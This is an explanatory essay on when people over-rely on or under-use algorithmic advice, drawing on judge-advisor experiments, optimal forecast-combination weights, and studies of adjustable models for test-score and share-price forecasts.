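# Over-reliance on AI advice when people are free to make the final decision

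## What discretion over the final decision means and how reliance is measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means giving an algorithm's recommendation more weight than its accuracy justifies, which makes the decision worse. "Algorithm" here means any statistical model or AI system that produces a forecast, score or recommendation, from a formula with eight inputs to a chatbot. Hospitals, courts and companies that use algorithms often leave the final decision to a person. They do this partly because they expect people to resist a system that nobody can overrule, and partly because they want someone to catch its mistakes. In experiments, the evidence that this discretion reduces resistance is much stronger than the evidence that it helps people catch mistakes.

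"Final-decision discretion" is the freedom a person has to change an algorithm's recommendation after seeing it. Suppose a café manager has to order croissants for Saturday, and her software forecasts that she will sell 60. Under full delegation, the software orders 60 and nobody can change it. Under limited adjustment, she may change the order by at most 5, to between 55 and 65. Under full discretion, she sees the forecast and can order any number. If the order has to wait for her review, there is a "human in the loop", and if she orders a number other than 60, she has overridden the algorithm.

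A limit on adjustment also forces her to rely on the software to some extent. If she would have ordered 40 without it, she must still order at least 55, even if the software's recommendation of 60 comes from a typing error in last week's sales figures.

### The judge-advisor experiment and the shift rate

Researchers mostly measure how much advice influences people with the judge-advisor system, a method borrowed from the psychology of human advice. A participant, the judge, makes a first estimate. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor, which may be a person or an algorithm, and makes a final estimate, often with a bonus for accuracy. In the usual version, the judge is free to ignore the advice and so has full discretion over the final estimate.

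The usual measure is the shift rate, which many papers call the weight of advice:

shift rate = (final forecast − first forecast) / (algorithm's forecast − first forecast)

If the café manager first estimates 40, sees the forecast of 60 and orders 55, her shift rate is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way to the forecast. A rate of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a rate of 1 means she adopted it. People occasionally move away from the advice, which gives a negative rate, or overshoot it, which gives a rate above 1. Researchers commonly set such values to 0 or 1. The rate is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If she first estimates 58, ordering one more or one fewer croissant changes the rate by 0.5, and if she first estimates 60, the rate is undefined because the denominator is zero.

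With human advisers, judges typically move about 0.3 of the way toward the advice on average, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. The paper also relays a warning that different behaviours can produce this average. Everyone might move 30% of the way, or three people in ten might adopt the advice outright while the other seven ignore it. These behaviours would call for different remedies.

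In yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, people can't move partway toward the algorithm's advice, so researchers count how often they switch to its answer or override it. Counting how often people agree with the algorithm is a weaker measure, because they might have made the same decision without it.

### Equal reliance, unequal accuracy

The shift rate describes behaviour without showing whether it was wise, and an average shift rate can obscure most of what matters. Suppose two café managers, Ana and Ben, have the same software and make the same first estimates. The software's forecast is right on Friday but badly wrong on Saturday, because the street outside is closed.

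| | Friday (good advice) | Saturday (bad advice) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate of both managers | 40 | 40 | |
| Software forecast | 60 | 60 | |
| Actual demand | 60 | 40 | |
| Ana's order (shift rate) | 50 (0.5) | 50 (0.5) | (0.5) |
| Ana's error | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben's order (shift rate) | 58 (0.9) | 42 (0.1) | (0.5) |
| Ben's error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ana and Ben both have an average shift rate of 0.5, but Ana's errors are five times as large. Ben relies on the software when it is accurate and mostly ignores it when it is not, perhaps because he has noticed the roadworks. Discrimination between good and bad advice can be measured as the shift rate on good advice minus the shift rate on bad advice, which is 0.8 for Ben and 0 for Ana. A manager with Ben's habits reversed would also average 0.5 but would be wrong by 18 croissants a day. The case for keeping a human in the loop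 as a check on errors depends on enough people being able to tell good advice from bad, as Ben does.

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked people to estimate the number of individuals in a photograph of a crowd, then showed them advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the last of their three experiments, half of the advice was correct and the other half was double the true number. People gave the bad advice less weight, by about 0.11 when it was attributed to the crowd and a little over 0.14 when it was attributed to the algorithm, and the size of the drop depended on how hard the picture was. Even the larger drop is modest for advice that was wrong by a factor of two.

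### How much weight advice deserves

We can call a shift rate too high only if we know what the right rate would have been. For numerical forecasts, the standard answer is to use the weights that give the combined forecast the smallest error variance. Bates and Granger worked this out for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

Suppose that neither the person nor the algorithm errs systematically upwards or downwards. The person's errors e_h have standard deviation s_h, the algorithm's errors e_a have standard deviation s_a, and the two sets of errors have correlation r. A positive r means that the two tend to miss in the same direction, as they would if both simply looked at last Saturday's sales. The person puts weight w on the algorithm and keeps 1 − w for the first estimate. The error of the final forecast is then (1 − w)·e_h + w·e_a, and its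 variance is

V(w) = (1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)·s_h² + 2w·s_a² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s_h·s_a = 0

Collecting the terms that contain w gives w·(s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a) = s_h² − r·s_h·s_a, and therefore

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors. It is positive unless the person and the algorithm always make the same error, so the solution is a minimum. A final forecast that puts weight w on the advice lies a fraction w of the way from the first estimate to the advice, so this w is also the best constant shift rate.

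The errors in the café manager's own forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 croissants. If the software's errors have a standard deviation of 5 and are uncorrelated with hers, w = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. The table adds some worse advisers and shows the results for a person who always averages the two forecasts.

| Algorithm's error (s_a) | Correlation (r) | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.5 |
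|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 13.2 |

Giving the software's estimate the same weight as the manager's own is under-reliance if the software is more accurate than she is and over-reliance if it is less accurate. An adviser whose errors are typically twice as large as hers still deserves a weight of 0.2 if the two sets of errors are independent, because some of them cancel out. If she gives it more than 0.2 she over-relies on it, and above 0.4 she would do better without any advice.

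In the last row the weight falls to zero. The numerator, s_h² − r·s_h·s_a, vanishes when r = s_h/s_a, here 10/20 = 0.5. An adviser who is much worse than the judge and errs in the same direction adds nothing useful. At a still higher correlation the best weight turns negative, which means the judge should move away from the advice. With s_a = 5 and r = 0.5, the best weight on the software is 1, so the manager should drop their own estimate. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives the general condition that a mixture can beat both of its components only if their correlation is below the smaller of s_a/s_h and s_h/s_a.

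The formula assumes unbiased forecasts and a loss that grows with the square of the error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still treats the Bates-Granger weights as the classical optimum under these assumptions. The best weights can change considerably if throwing away ten croissants costs much less than turning away ten customers. More important for over-reliance, the formula gives one weight for all cases, so somebody like Ben, who can tell which forecasts are bad, can beat it.

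Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared actual shift rates with benchmarks of this kind. They told some participants that the advice came from one person drawn at random from a pool of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. Two equally accurate people should split the difference, so the right weight on a random peer is 0.5. An average over 314 people is so much more accurate than one guess that the right weight is almost 1. Participants gave the peer a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm than on the peer, but fell much further short of the right weight for it (by 0.66, against 0.26 for the peer). An experiment can therefore be reported as showing that people "rely heavily on algorithms" even when they should rely on them much more.

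### Algorithm aversion

For a long time the main worry was that people would use algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted how well the applicant, a real business-school student, had done as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built on the same data could make the predictions for them. Most participants first did 15 practice cases with feedback on the model's forecasts, their own or both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose once whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten further cases.

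People who had seen the model make forecasting mistakes chose it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. Yet the groups that saw both were among the least likely to choose the model. In two of the studies, the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers, and the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing a human make those larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

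Participants in these studies had to hand over all ten forecasts or none, so they could not use the model and correct only the forecasts that looked wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues left open how to reduce the aversion. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency first among the causes of aversion: some people would rather find their own way than follow an app, or pick their own shares than leave it to an automated adviser. If people dislike losing control, giving some of it back may reduce their aversion. In 2018, Dietvorst and the same two colleagues reported experiments on this, in which people could adjust the model's forecasts. Sunstein and Gaffe also point out that preferring human judgment is not a mistake where humans do better. The value of any remedy for aversion therefore depends on how good the algorithm is.

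### Algorithm appreciation

A few years later, Logg and colleagues found the opposite. In their simplest experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Half were told that the figure was the average estimate of earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. The weight participants gave the advice was 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithmic one. The researchers named this algorithm appreciation. When 119 academics, many of them specialists in judgment and decision-making, predicted the results of a similar experiment on romantic attraction, on average they wrongly expected people to prefer the human advice.

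The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on the algorithm's record, and in the 2015 studies, too, people without such feedback either preferred the model or were indifferent. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would set their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is probably confidence in one's own judgment.

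Appreciation is also not the same as over-reliance. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the participants who relied more on the algorithm made more accurate estimates. If the advice had been bad, the same extra reliance would have made their estimates less accurate, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed.

### Automation bias

Research on cockpits and control rooms starts with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because no prompt appeared. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to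 shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes a more controlled test. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, during which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and only one student followed none.

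Too much trust in the aid does not obviously explain why students followed its wrong directives. The aid was right 94% of the time, and the students who used it estimated about 82%, so if anything they trusted it too little. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and still defers to the machine. Skitka's count of errors could include both. A designer would want to know which form is at work, because a clearer gauge might help someone who isn't looking but would do little for someone who looks and defers.

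Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they gave roughly eleven more correct responses. They did much worse on the twelve events where it failed and a human check was supposed to matter, giving about six fewer correct responses.

### Three claims about discretion

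People who worry about algorithm aversion see discretion as a remedy, because being able to overrule a model may make people more willing to use it. Those who have read the cockpit studies see a risk that the person making the final decision may approve the model's errors while everyone else assumes that someone is checking. European legislators have relied on such a person in their rules on human oversight. Arguments on both sides often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence.

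The willingness claim is that people use an algorithm more readily when they are allowed to change its output. An experimenter can test this without any bad advice by offering the same algorithm to two groups, letting only one group adjust its output, and counting how many people in each group choose to use it.

The discrimination claim is that people with full discretion fail to tell good advice from bad. A test of this claim has to vary the quality of the advice but can give everyone the same freedom. If people shift toward good and bad advice at nearly equal rates, the claim holds for that task, whatever the average shift rate.

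The causal claim is that discretion itself makes people rely more on bad advice than they would if their choices were restricted. To test it, an experimenter has to vary both the participants' discretion and the quality of the advice. A study that gives everyone full discretion cannot support the claim, however badly the participants do, because it has no comparison group with less discretion.

It is also the least obvious of the claims. Suppose that the forecast of 60 croissants is wrong and that the manager's own number, 40, is right. Under full delegation the order is 60, under limited adjustment it is at least 55, and under full discretion she can order 40. As long as she has to use the software, more freedom only gives her more room to depart from a bad forecast. But discretion could still increase reliance on bad advice indirectly. She might refuse software that places orders by itself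 but accept software that only advises, and then follow forecasts she would otherwise never have received. She might also defend a number more stubbornly once she has approved it herself. Whether either happens often enough to outweigh the errors she catches is an empirical question.

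## Forecasting student test scores: the right to adjust raises use of a model

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey directly tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust it. The paper appeared in *Management Science* in 2018, and researchers who recommend discretion as a cure for algorithm aversion still cite it. Unlike in their 2015 studies, some participants could choose the model and still change its forecasts.

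### The first experiment

In a university laboratory, the 288 participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school seniors to predict the seniors' percentile scores on a standardised maths test. A statistical model built on data from thousands of seniors used only the same nine facts, and the researchers truthfully told everyone that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their official forecasts were off by no more than 5 percentiles on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles, and an average error above 25 earned nothing. An average error of 17.5 would earn $2.

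The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Three of the groups had to choose, before the first forecast, whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. These groups differed in how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose it. Participants in the fourth group did not have to choose. They saw the model's forecast for each pupil and could enter any number they liked.

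| Group | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average distance from the model (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't change | None | 32% | 18.7 |
| Adjust by 10 | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 4.7 |
| Overrule 10 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| Use freely | Any change to any forecast | No choice | 8.2 |

The right to make limited changes more than doubled the share of people who chose the model. The distances in the last column are harder to compare because they cover different sets of people. The 18.7 is the distance between the model's forecasts and those that people in the first group made without seeing the model's. The figures for the two middle groups include only people who chose the model, who probably had a higher opinion of it than the others did.

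People who chose the model also tended to change fewer forecasts than they were allowed to. Those who could overrule ten changed 8.5 on average, and only 39% changed all ten.

Participants who couldn't change the model made less accurate forecasts than each of the other three groups and earned smaller bonuses. The reported test statistics imply differences in error of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the gap to how few people in that group used the model, since people in the group were no worse at forecasting on their own. In the group that could use the model freely, nobody's average error exceeded 28 percentiles. Seeing the model's forecast first seems to have kept people from straying very far from it.

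### More use without better forecasts

In an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also describe a version in which 1,040 online participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model was off by 4.3 ranks on average. Only 47% of participants chose to use it when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 75% when they could adjust each one by up to 5 ranks and 77% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

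Yet the group that could overrule ten forecasts was no more accurate than the group that could change nothing, despite using the model far more. Those who chose the model moved the ten changeable forecasts by 4.2 ranks on average, about the same as the model's average error. Those who turned it down had an average error of 9.0 ranks, compared with 7.7 for those who turned it down in the group that could change nothing. The researchers suspect that careless forecasters were the most likely to refuse such a flexible offer. The group with the 5-rank limit was somewhat more accurate than the group that could change nothing, though the difference was only marginally significant.

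Choosing ten forecasts to overrule helps only if people can tell which forecasts most need changing. On the airline task, they evidently couldn't do this well enough to benefit.

### How little control is enough

The researchers then tested how much freedom people need before they will accept a model. They had 816 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, forecast test scores. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively. There was no detectable difference in willingness between the three limits, and all three groups forecast more accurately than the group that could make no changes.

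On average, those who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, less than even these small limits allowed. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little about having more. They note that they tested only limits between 2 and 10, so a limit of 1 might put people off and a limit of 20 might attract more.

A limit of 2 percentiles leaves little room to correct the model's errors. Even if a participant always knew whether the forecast was too high or too low and always used the full allowance, the average error would fall from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5 at best. With a limit of 10, the same participant could reduce it to 7.5. People were about equally willing to use the model under both limits, so most of them can't have been attracted by the power to correct its larger mistakes. This matters for a hospital or a company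 that wants staff to accept a model and also to catch its errors. A token right to adjust might fully win their acceptance while giving everyone the false impression that the errors are being caught.

The wish for control doesn't seem specific to algorithms. In another experiment, researchers offered about 2,000 people forecasts from either a model or an earlier participant, and described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%.

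### After people see the errors

All these participants chose before they had used the model or received any feedback, whereas people in the 2015 studies became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. The last experiment therefore had two rounds of ten test-score forecasts, with feedback in between. In the first round, the researchers assigned a method to each of the 818 participants. Half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely.

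Everyone in this round received the model's forecasts, so the results show how the freedom to adjust them affects accuracy. Free adjusters made significantly larger errors than the model alone. Limited adjusters' errors fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Free adjusters earned slightly smaller bonuses, averaging 18 cents compared with 19 cents for the others.

Even so, both groups of adjusters were more satisfied with their method than people who had to accept the model's forecasts, and limited adjusters were about as satisfied as free ones. After the feedback, participants chose whether to use the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or the model with adjustments in the second round. The adjustments on offer were limited for some and free for others. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way. Being able to adjust the forecasts at first led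 some people to rely on the model entirely. Of those who had adjusted its forecasts in the first round, 30% now chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had had to accept them.

People who had adjusted the model's forecasts also had more confidence in the model's forecasts than in their own, while people who had started with the unchangeable model had more confidence in their own. Part of this difference may arise because people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none themselves in the first round, so they never learned how large their own errors would have been.

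The evidence that freedom to adjust a model's forecasts makes people more tolerant of its errors is weaker. In the draft, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that only people who had to accept the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning their results. They left this finding out of the main text of the published version because participants had by then also read about two other methods. Their ratings might have dropped because those alternatives looked attractive.

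The second round gives the clearest figures on limited and unlimited adjustment.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average distance from the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 18.2 |
| Adjust by up to 10 | 5.0 | 17.9 |
| Adjust freely | 7.7 | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 14.7 | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so some of the differences may reflect who chose which method. But the researchers decided which form of adjustment to offer each person, and participants offered the limited form made smaller errors than those offered the free one. The limit improved accuracy here because it kept people close to a model that forecast better than they did.

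People who could make limited adjustments did about as well as the model alone, and the difference of 0.3 percentiles was not significant. Their changes averaged 5 percentiles, and would have cut the error by about 5 percentiles if they had all moved forecasts in the right direction without overshooting. Most of the helpful changes must therefore have been offset by harmful ones. The limit kept people from doing much damage, but they showed little sign of knowing which forecasts were wrong.

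They also had little chance to have information the model lacked, because it used the same nine facts. People at work often do have such information. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies by Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, who found that experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced error but small ones didn't help. In such a company, a tight limit would allow only the small adjustments that don't help.

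### Later tests

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic experiment with a new task. Their 280 participants forecast hourly bike rentals from the weather and time of day, with a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. Of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 51% chose the model, compared with 74% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw the model's forecasts and used them as they wished.

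The average errors were 128 bikes with the unchangeable model, 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with free use. The last two did not differ significantly, and the comparison between them is uneven because about a quarter of the limited-adjustment group had turned the model down and forecast without seeing its numbers, while everyone in the free group saw them. The first round of the 2016 paper's last experiment avoids this problem and is better evidence on the effect of a limit. All three groups did worse on average than the model would have done alone.

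Bohlen and colleagues were more hopeful about individual participants. They report that 68 of the 280 beat the model, 67 of them with access to its forecasts, and suggest that these people had found and corrected its shortcomings. Some may have, but the count alone is not evidence of skill. Around 165 participants could both see and change the forecasts, and small random changes would let nearly half of them beat the model over 20 forecasts by luck.

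The study also tested whether explaining the model could replace giving people control. Half of the participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 64% of those who saw the charts and 60% of those who didn't, a difference well within chance. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

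Adjusting a forecast gives people control over the outcome. They can also have control over the process, meaning a say in how the model is built. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested both kinds of control on two online platforms. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Combining process and outcome control worked no better than either alone. They only partly replicated the original outcome-control result, and they warn that such findings are hard to reproduce.

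Giving people a say in the process might sometimes improve the forecasts as well. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites evidence that people who can choose the model are more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst ones.

The original laboratory result, in which the right to adjust a model raised its use from 32% to 76%, probably overstates the usual effect. In the online experiments by Dietvorst's team and by Bohlen's, the increase was between 21 and 30 percentage points. That is still a large effect for a change that is so easy to make, though I expect it to vary because Cheng and Chouldechova only partly replicated it.

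### The same rise in use with a worse model

Getting more people to use the model improved the forecasts in these experiments because the model was better than the people. Let u be the share of a group that uses the model, E_m the average error of those who use it, and E_h the average error of those who rely on themselves. Then

group's average error = u·E_m + (1 − u)·E_h

If u rises by d and the two errors stay the same, the group's error changes by d·(E_m − E_h). More use therefore lowers the group's error when E_m is smaller than E_h and raises it when E_m is larger.

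In the second round, E_m was about 18.2 percentiles and E_h was 24.5. If use rises from 32% to 76%, as it did in the laboratory, the group's error changes by 0.44 × (18.2 − 24.5), a drop of about 2.8 percentiles. If the model were instead off by 35 percentiles on average, and people's adjustments again roughly cancelled out, the same rise in use would change the error by 0.44 × (35 − 24.5), an increase of about 4.6 percentiles.

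People might adjust a bad model more skilfully than a good one, since their own judgment would have more to add, but a limit of 10 percentiles would stop them from correcting it enough. Even if they moved every forecast as far as allowed in the right direction, their errors would still average at least 25 percentiles, slightly more than if they had ignored the model. If they could adjust freely, they could discard a bad forecast entirely, provided they recognised it as bad.

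They might also refuse to use such a model at all. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unwilling to use algorithms much less accurate than theirs. But both they and Bohlen's team told participants the model's average error, so participants didn't have to work out from the forecasts whether the model was worth using.

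## Forecasting share prices: similar reliance on a good and a bad algorithm

In the test-score experiments, the model's forecasts were more accurate than most people's. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) also gave some participants an algorithm much less accurate than they were, and told them its average error. Participants who had not practised the task and could enter any number moved their forecasts about halfway toward the algorithm's, whether its stated error was 4.9% or 18.4%.

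### The task and the two algorithms

In December 2020, 288 students at Osaka University took part online. They saw charts showing twelve months of closing prices for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The charts showed no names or dates, and every price series started at 100. The students had to forecast the price 30 days after each chart ended. One chart, for example, ended at 83.96, and the price 30 days later was 78.47. The good algorithm forecast 84.25 and the bad one 88.90.

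The researchers measured errors as a percentage of the true price:

percentage error = |forecast − true price| / true price × 100

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of this figure over many forecasts. On the chart above, the good algorithm was off by 7.4% and the bad one by 13.3%. Pay depended on one randomly drawn chart. A perfect final forecast earned 200 points, each percentage point of error deducted 10 points, and an error above 20% earned nothing. Each point was worth 6 yen, so a participant could earn at most 1,200 yen this way.

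Participants played financial advisers whose company had built a forecasting "robot". Half of the groups read that its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was around 4.9%, and the other half that it was around 18.4%. The screen showed this figure again whenever participants made a final decision, so they didn't have to remember it. But each participant dealt with only one robot and had no other to compare it with.

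Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022) describe the algorithms in the appendix to the working paper, which has the same title. Both used the same neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, but the good version went through its training data 15 times and the bad version only twice. The stated errors came from 5,311 test forecasts.

Each participant completed two tasks, with ten charts in each. In both tasks, they first forecast all ten prices alone and then saw the algorithm's forecasts. In the choosing task, they had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's. In the free task, they could enter any number. The order of the tasks was random, and participants got no feedback during either.

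Some groups first practised on ten other charts and then learned how large their errors had been. Some of these groups also saw the algorithm's errors on the practice charts.

| Preparation | People with the good algorithm | People with the bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 49 | 50 |
| Practice, own errors shown | 47 | 45 |
| Practice, own and algorithm's errors shown | 50 | 47 |

### Reliance without practice

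| Task and algorithm | Shift rate | Error of first forecast | Error of final forecast | Error of algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, good | 0.624 | 7.6% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Choosing, bad | 0.476 | 8.2% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| Free, good | 0.515 | 8.7% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Free, bad | 0.469 | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.4% |

In the choosing task, the average shift rate is the share of charts on which people took the algorithm's forecast. They took the good algorithm's forecast on 62% of charts and the bad one's on 48%, a significant difference. In the free task, the difference in average shift rate was only 0.046 and was not significant. Since people gave the two algorithms nearly the same weight, the good one improved their forecasts and the bad one worsened them.

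Tse and colleagues expected inexperienced people to make little use of the accuracy figure. Somebody who has never forecast a share price has no idea whether they would do better than an average error of 18.4%. After each task, participants compared their own accuracy with the algorithm's on a scale from −5 (far worse) to 5 (far better). In the free task, the average rating was −0.39 with the good algorithm and −0.54 with the bad one. People whose own errors averaged under 9% thought they were slightly less accurate than an algorithm with a stated error of 18.4%.

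The non-significant difference in the free task doesn't show that people ignored the accuracy figure. With about 50 people in each group, the published standard errors are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.15. Tse and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 252 new participants, without the story about financial advisers and their company. Among people who decided freely without practice, the shift rate was 0.514 for the good algorithm and 0.421 for the bad one, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. Together, the two experiments suggest that people relied a little more on the good algorithm, by perhaps 0.08.

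### The weight each algorithm deserved

We can judge these rates with the best-weight formula from the first section. During practice, people's own errors averaged about 8%. If their errors were independent of the algorithm's, the best weights would be

good algorithm: 8² / (8² + 4.9²) = 0.73

bad algorithm: 8² / (8² + 18.4²) = 0.16

The best weights for the two algorithms differ by 0.57, about seven times the 0.08 difference between the weights people gave them. In the free task, inexperienced people gave the good algorithm too little weight and the bad one almost three times as much as they should have.

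These benchmarks are rough, partly because they use MAPE in place of the standard deviation of the errors. The substitution makes no difference if both sets of errors have the same-shaped distribution, because the two measures then differ by a constant factor that cancels out. The bad algorithm also did better on the charts in the experiment than on the test data, with an error of 13.4% in the free task and only 10.14% on the practice charts. Someone who trusted the practice figure would have had reason to give the bad algorithm a weight of 0.38.

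The errors were probably not independent, either. Tse and colleagues list every price in the appendix, so we can test the simple rule of forecasting that the price will stay where the chart ends. This rule would have been off by an average of 5.8% in the choosing task and 7.0% in the free task, about the same as the good algorithm (5.9% and 6.9%). The participants saw the last price on the screen too, but their own first forecasts were on average less accurate than repeating it.

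Suppose that both the person and the algorithm start from the last price and add some guesswork of their own. When the share then jumps unexpectedly, both miss the jump, and their errors are positively correlated. If s is the size of the shared error, s² replaces r·s_h·s_a in the formula:

best weight = (s_h² − s²) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2s²)

In the free task, s is about 7.0, the error of the last-price rule. For people who had practised and had the bad algorithm, s_h is 8.2 and s_a is 13.4, so the best weight on its advice is 0.12. For the good algorithm, the best weight is about 1, because its errors came almost entirely from unexpected price moves. By this calculation, people relied far too much on the bad algorithm and far too little on the good one.

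Tse and colleagues conclude that participants relied on the good algorithm about as much as they should have. The choosing task mostly supports this conclusion, since final forecasts were at most about 0.25 percentage points worse than the algorithm's. In the free task, however, all three groups with the good algorithm made significantly larger errors than the algorithm alone, by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so they would have done better to copy its forecasts.

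### What practice changed

People who practised learned that their forecasts were typically off by about 8%. They used this to judge the algorithm's stated error, which was 4.9% for the good algorithm and 18.4% for the bad one. In the free task, people who had seen only their own practice errors gave the good algorithm a weight of 0.435 and the bad one 0.171, a difference of 0.26, up from 0.05 without practice. People with the bad algorithm now rated their own forecasts as more accurate than the algorithm's, by 1.0 points on the same scale.

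All of this improvement came from lower reliance on the bad algorithm. Practice didn't raise reliance on the good algorithm, even though people saw that it was better than they were. In the choosing task, practice lowered the rate of reliance on the good algorithm from 0.624 to 0.481. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but they also suggest that inexperienced people had expected their forecasts to be off by more than 8%. Learning that they were more accurate than they had expected would make people trust themselves more, whichever algorithm they had.

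Also seeing the algorithm's practice errors made little difference to reliance in the free task, which was 0.482 for the good algorithm and 0.168 for the bad one. In the choosing task, reliance on the bad algorithm was 0.277 with this extra feedback and 0.198 without it. The article describes this increase as significant, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.134 after correcting for multiple comparisons. An increase would have been reasonable, because the bad algorithm's practice error of 10.14% was much smaller than the 18.4% people had read about.

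Even after practice, the bad algorithm made people's forecasts worse.

| Practice feedback | Task | Error of first forecast | Error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own errors | Choosing | 6.551% | 7.817% |
| Own errors | Free | 8.182% | 8.726% |
| Own and algorithm's errors | Choosing | 7.147% | 8.024% |
| Own and algorithm's errors | Free | 8.636% | 9.097% |

All four increases were statistically significant. These people had good evidence that they were better than the algorithm, and on average they said they were, but they would have done better if they had ignored its advice.

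The average weight of 0.171 did harm, even though the formula gives 0.16 as the best weight when errors are independent. Correlated errors explain part of this, since they lower the best weight to about 0.12, but a constant weight of 0.171 would still have been nearly harmless. People probably moved toward the advice by different amounts on different charts. They may have moved a long way on some and not at all on others, which can produce the same average weight with larger errors.

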